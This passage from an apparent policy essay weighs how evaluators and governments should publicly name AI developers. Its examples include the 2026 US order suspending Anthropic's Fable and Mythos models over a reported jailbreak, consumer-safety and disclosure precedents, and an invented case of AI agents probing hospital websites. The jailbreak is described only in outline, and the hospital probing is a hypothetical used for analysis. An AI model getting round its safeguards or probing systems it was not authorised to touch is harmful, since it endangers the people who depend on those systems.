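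Several developers have since accepted a broader safe harbour in Europe. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate, legally or technically, over their tests or published findings. Among other conditions, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse personal data. The developer generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

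OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

These promises cover evaluators that receive access through the scheme, under criteria that the developer sets. A student who tests ChatGPT from an ordinary account may still face a ban. The volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents across public wikis didn't need access to its models, so a safe harbour like this would not have protected them if the company had sued.

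## What procedure should come before a name is published?

The EU's code lets a developer delay an evaluator's findings for weeks, but in June 2026 US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models they considered a threat to national security, according to a source close to the company.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos was available only to a small group of partners. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

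Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. The company's source described a 1 p.m. call that set the 90-minute deadline without giving details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

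### Accusations without a published finding

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) pointed out that the government didn't publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The public learned about the order from journalists and Anthropic.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public explanation. He wrote on X that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). Other officials made harsher accusations anonymously. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Another claimed in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the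 model anyway.

A jailbreak is evidence about a model's safeguards, but it does not by itself show that a company's practices are reckless, and Anthropic's side disputed that accusation. The company said it had received explicit government approval to release Fable, and a source close to it told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been at a wellness retreat. An official said the company had given the retreat as the reason nobody could reach him, while Anthropic's source said there was no retreat and that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A written notice and a written reply would have settled much of this.

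Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the same newspaper. Anthropic therefore knew what the government feared but not what evidence it had.

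Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had seen the research, agreed that nothing in it justified such a strong reaction. According to Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*, Sacks replied that a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable was obviously serious.

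The experts' view deserves some weight because they had read the research, but officials may have had classified information that the experts lacked. Without a published finding, the public can't tell whether the government overreacted.

### How the Fable order ended

According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American institutions on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. In return, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

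Anthropic also trained a new filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It adds that the government's testers at CAISI found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary of CAISI's view, it is hard to reconcile with the decision to take Fable away from every customer. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Lutnick announced only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. He didn't say whether the original report had justified the order.

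Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, accepted that officials need discretion over national security but criticised "the absence of any meaningful process". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supported government oversight of dangerous models but objected that this decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The R Street Institute noted that an executive order signed that same month explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing of advanced models. More than 100 security experts and executives eventually signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

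Other critics doubted that the government had the power to issue the order. Export law covers the release of technology to foreigners, but a customer who sends a question to Fable never receives the model itself, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explained. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

The government's best defence is urgency. If officials honestly believed that hostile states could use Fable as a weapon, they couldn't wait weeks for a hearing. But they could have shown Anthropic the Amazon report before the deadline and published their reasons during the 18 days the controls lasted. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amodei himself had called that month for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

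### What US law requires before a product warning

American law already has a detailed procedure for naming the makers of ordinary goods. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees products such as toys and furniture. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, it has to take several steps before it publishes information that would let people readily identify a manufacturer:

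1. It sends the company a summary and a reasonable opportunity to comment, normally at least 15 days before publication.
2. It takes reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, that publishing it is fair and that doing so serves the purposes of the Act.
3. If the company disputes the accuracy of a document and the CPSC still wants to publish it, the agency gives at least five more days' notice. The company can ask a federal court to stop it.
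4. If the CPSC later finds that it published something misleading about a product's safety or a company's practices, it has to retract it in an equivalent way.

The CPSC can shorten the notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. The procedure doesn't apply once the agency has gone to court over an imminent hazard, or when it has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule.

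Companies that report their own hazards get more protection. The CPSC generally can't publish those reports unless the company agrees, or the agency starts a formal case, accepts a plan to fix the problem, or makes a finding about public safety. This lowers the risk to companies of reporting honestly, but keeps some of the best evidence from the public.

In *CPSC v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency must follow section 6(b) even when someone requests records under freedom-of-information law. Consumer groups had asked for accident reports about televisions, and the manufacturers had sued to stop their release.

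### Has section 6(b) delayed warnings?

Critics of section 6(b) often cite the Rock 'n Play, a sloping infant sleeper made by Fisher-Price. On 5 April 2019 the CPSC and the company issued a joint warning that mentioned 10 deaths. Three days later the magazine Consumer Reports linked the product to at least 32 deaths, partly because the CPSC had accidentally released data that identified manufacturers. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April.

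The recall came so soon after the article that publicity probably hastened it. It is less clear how much section 6(b) contributed to the earlier delay, because the CPSC could have used the public safety exception sooner. But an agency that expects a lawsuit may prefer to negotiate the wording of a warning, which gives the company influence over what parents hear and when.

The exception has allowed faster warnings. In April 2021 the CPSC warned families with small children to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after a child died. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading", then recalled the treadmill 18 days later and apologised for its first response. Waiting for Peloton to agree would have delayed the warning to parents.

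Delaying publication of the name is especially dangerous with consumer products because people need the name to know what to avoid. A parent can't stop using a dangerous infant sleeper without knowing which one it is. But a hospital under attack by AI agents can often block the traffic without knowing who made the model, so an evaluator can warn the hospital immediately and take longer to decide whether to name the developer.

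### Advice for agencies since 1973

Section 6(b) binds only one agency. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on fair procedure, recommended rules on adverse publicity for all agencies. Adverse publicity is the legal term for an official statement that harms a named party's reputation.

The conference recommended that agencies publish rules on how they use publicity. They should generally not publicise a pending investigation of a named party unless waiting would create a significant risk to health or safety or cause substantial economic harm. If an accusation has only a limited basis, the agency should say so prominently. Where practicable, it should warn the named party in advance so that the party can prepare an answer. It should correct mistakes through the same channels as the original statement.

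Ernest Gellhorn, the law professor whose research led to the recommendation, had studied cases such as the cranberry scare of 1959. Shortly before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary announced that inspectors had found a weedkiller in some cranberries from Oregon and Washington. The announcement was true, but shoppers couldn't tell which berries were safe, so they stopped buying cranberries from anywhere, although most of the crop was clean. The government later paid growers millions of dollars in compensation.

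An AI warning can cause the same problem. If one experimental model misbehaves in one test, a headline about "Company X's AI" will make customers worry about unrelated products.

The 1973 recommendation is only advice, and officials ignored much of it in the Fable case. The conference expected agencies to take responsibility for what their staff said in public, but nobody has to correct an unnamed official's accusation of "recklessness".

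### Why the UK's financial regulator retreated

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tried to name firms under investigation more often. It normally did so only in exceptional circumstances, but in February 2024 it proposed naming them whenever it judged that this was in the public interest, with one business day's notice. The FCA argued that publicity would encourage witnesses to come forward and would show other firms what conduct it was investigating.

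Banks and politicians objected that announcing an investigation could ruin a firm that had done nothing wrong. The FCA's own figures supported them, since roughly two-thirds of its recent investigations had ended without any action.

The FCA revised its plan in November 2024, offering firms 10 business days' notice and promising to consider the harm to them. In March 2025 it dropped the public interest test for the firms it regulates because it could not win enough support. It kept the less contested parts of the plan, under which it would confirm investigations that were already public, name suspected unauthorised businesses to protect consumers, and publish more about other investigations without identifying the firms.

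The retreat doesn't prove that early naming is harmful, because many of the objectors were firms that the FCA might have named. But the share of investigations that end without action is a good reason for caution. A regulator could calculate the same share for its AI investigations before choosing a rule. The case for an early announcement is stronger when the developer has already admitted its part, as OpenAI had before California announced its investigation.

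### How long do software researchers wait?

People who find flaws in software usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the responsible company privately and publishing after an agreed or fixed time. The CERT Coordination Center, a security organisation at Carnegie Mellon University, generally waits 45 days before publishing. Google's Project Zero gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it.

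The deadline stops a company from delaying publication forever, and waiting until then protects users while the company prepares a fix. Both sides also know the date in advance, so they have less to argue about.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of partial announcements. About a week after it reports a flaw to a company, it now publishes the names of the company and product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. This names the company long before the repair is ready, but does limited damage because people expect software to have flaws. An announcement that a developer's agents may have attacked a hospital would do much more damage, even if it were no more detailed.

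A ninety-day deadline would also be far too long for an attack by AI agents, since a developer can switch off its own agents within minutes. If the agents have already stopped, the developer needs time to check its records but may not have to repair anything. An evaluator should therefore base the deadline on what the developer has to do before publication.

### Proposals for AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adapts software vulnerability disclosure to AI. It proposes a standard report for flaws, programmes at developers to receive these reports, and a coordination centre to pass them on to other affected developers. The centre matters because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others. If a researcher tells only the first company, publishing the flaw would put the rest at risk.

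Audits could support a finding about a developer's practices, which a flaw report rarely can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that outside auditors use confidential records to check whether developers' claims about safety and security are true. It sets out four assurance levels, from short checks with limited access to continuous verification that would work even if a company tried to deceive the auditor. Readers who know the level could judge how much a clean result means. Brundage runs an institute that promotes such audits, so he has an interest in the idea, but he also knows how a developer works from his time at OpenAI.

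Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which includes METR and Transluce, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

| Procedure | Evidence | Conflicts of interest | Right of reply | Redaction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6(b) | Reasonable steps to ensure accuracy | No specific rule | Usually 15 days | Trade secrets | Equivalent retraction |
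| 1973 recommendation | Prominent notice if the basis is limited | No specific rule | Advance notice where practicable | Little on pending investigations | Same channels as the original |
| Software disclosure | Enough detail for the company to confirm the flaw | Varies | Often 45 or 90 days | Technical details until the deadline or repair | Updated advisory |
| Longpre and colleagues | Standard report on the system, the flaw and its severity | Not a main subject | The developer receives the report and can respond | Dangerous details while developers fix the flaw | Updates to the report's status |
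| Brundage and colleagues | Confidential records, systems and staff | Disclosure of financial ties, limits on moving between roles | The developer takes part in the audit | Public summary of a confidential report | New assessments as systems change |
| Evaluators' standards | Enough access to support the conclusion | Disclosure of payments and other ties | The developer can often check facts | Sensitive details, with the limits disclosed | No common rule |

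The Fable dispute led to another proposal, for judging evidence. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

A scale like this would have shown where the two sides disagreed in June. Anthropic would have given the Fable jailbreak a low rating on the first point because weaker models found the same flaws, while Sacks would presumably have given it a high one. The companies drafting the scale sell the models or the computing services that run them, so an institute such as CAISI, or an evaluator with no financial ties to those companies, would be a more credible judge of the rating.

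None of these proposals fully covers an outsider who finds traces of an attack and must decide whether to name a company. Flaw reports are meant for researchers who already know whose system it is, and an audit needs the developer's cooperation and may take months.

### An invented case

Suppose an evaluator discovers that AI agents have been probing the websites of 14 hospitals for weaknesses since Monday. The agents haven't broken in but are still trying. The evaluator is 80% sure, based on the network traffic and the agents' messages, that Company X is running them. The most likely alternative is that one of Company X's customers is running them.

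The evaluator should first contact the hospitals and the national cyber defence agency, ideally within an hour or two. They need the addresses the traffic comes from, the times, and the pages the agents are targeting. The evaluator is nearly certain of these facts, so its doubts about Company X are no reason to wait.

The evaluator should contact Company X's security team at the same time, with enough logs for the company to check whether the agents are its own. It should ask the company to stop the agents if they are, and to preserve its records either way. The evaluator should also alert the cloud service that hosts the traffic. The service may refuse to tell an outsider which customer is renting the computers, but it can contact that customer or cut off the attack.

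Before going further, the evaluator should check for conflicts of interest. If it receives funding from a rival of Company X or hopes to get access to Company X's next model, it should disclose this and ask another group to review the evidence. The evaluator could remove the suspected developer's name from the logs it shares, so that the reviewers judge for themselves who was responsible.

Three days is a reasonable deadline for Company X to say whether it is responsible, because OpenAI needed about that long after contacting Hugging Face to recognise its own agents. Company X should immediately stop any agents it recognises as its own. If the agents are still probing after 24 hours, the evaluator can publish a warning to all hospitals without naming a developer.

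Whether an evaluator should name Company X depends on how much good the name would do. Suppose that naming it correctly would do 10 units of good, because customers and other victims would learn something useful. Naming it wrongly would do 50 units of harm, because it would hurt an innocent company and might lead investigators away from the real attacker. If the evaluator is 80% sure that Company X is responsible, the expected good is 0.8 × 10, or 8, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 50, or 10, so the evaluator should wait.

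The company's answer may change the calculation. Suppose that if Company X is responsible, it has a 40% chance of confirming this, a 30% chance of denying it and a 30% chance of not replying. If it isn't responsible, it has an 80% chance of denying responsibility and a 20% chance of not replying.

| Answer after three days | Probability that Company X is responsible | Expected gain from naming | Expected cost of error |
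|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| No reply | 86% | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| Denial | 60% | 6 | 20 |

A denial should make the evaluator less confident that Company X is responsible, even though guilty companies sometimes deny responsibility. The evaluator's confidence should fall much further if the company also supplies logs that point to a customer. The evaluator shouldn't end the inquiry because of a denial alone, and could ask the cyber agency to compare the company's records with the hospitals'.

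If Company X doesn't reply, the case for naming it is only slightly stronger than the case against. The evaluator should confirm that someone received the message before treating silence as evidence, because a small company may have nobody reading its security inbox at the weekend.

Three days is sometimes too long to wait. If the agents break into a hospital and Company X ignores requests to stop them, public pressure might be the fastest way to reach its senior managers. Suppose publishing the name is now worth 30 units, another invented figure. With an 80% chance that the accusation is correct, the expected benefit is 24 units and the expected harm from a mistake is still 10, so the evaluator should publish immediately, after giving the company whatever notice it can, even if that is only an hour.

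The company should also be held to the deadline. If Company X asks for two more weeks, it should have to explain what it would check in that time and why it couldn't check it sooner. The CPSC's experience suggests a company will use open-ended negotiation to soften the wording.

If Company X never replies and the evaluator decides to name it, the statement could read:

"Since 2 March, AI agents have probed 14 hospital websites for weaknesses. We have found no successful intrusion. We estimate an 86% chance that Company X was running these agents, and the most likely alternative is that one of its customers was. We sent our evidence to Company X on 4 March and have confirmed that its security team received it, but the company has not replied. We have not assessed its safety practices."

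The headline should be as careful as the statement, since many people will read nothing else. "Company X probably ran agents that probed hospitals" is fair, but "Company X hacks hospitals" is false even if the evaluator has identified the right company.

The evaluator should leave out the content of the attacks, the weaknesses it found and the names of hospitals that haven't fixed them. It should publish enough of the remaining evidence for other researchers to check its reasoning. If Company X replies later, the evaluator should put the reply at the top of the same page, where people who follow an old link will see it.

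If the agents turn out to belong to a customer, the evaluator should correct the headline, explain the mistake and send the correction to every hospital, official and journalist who received the accusation. It should also keep the original text available and clearly labeled. Otherwise, readers who remember the first version won't be able to tell what changed, and Company X won't be able to show them that the accusation was wrong.
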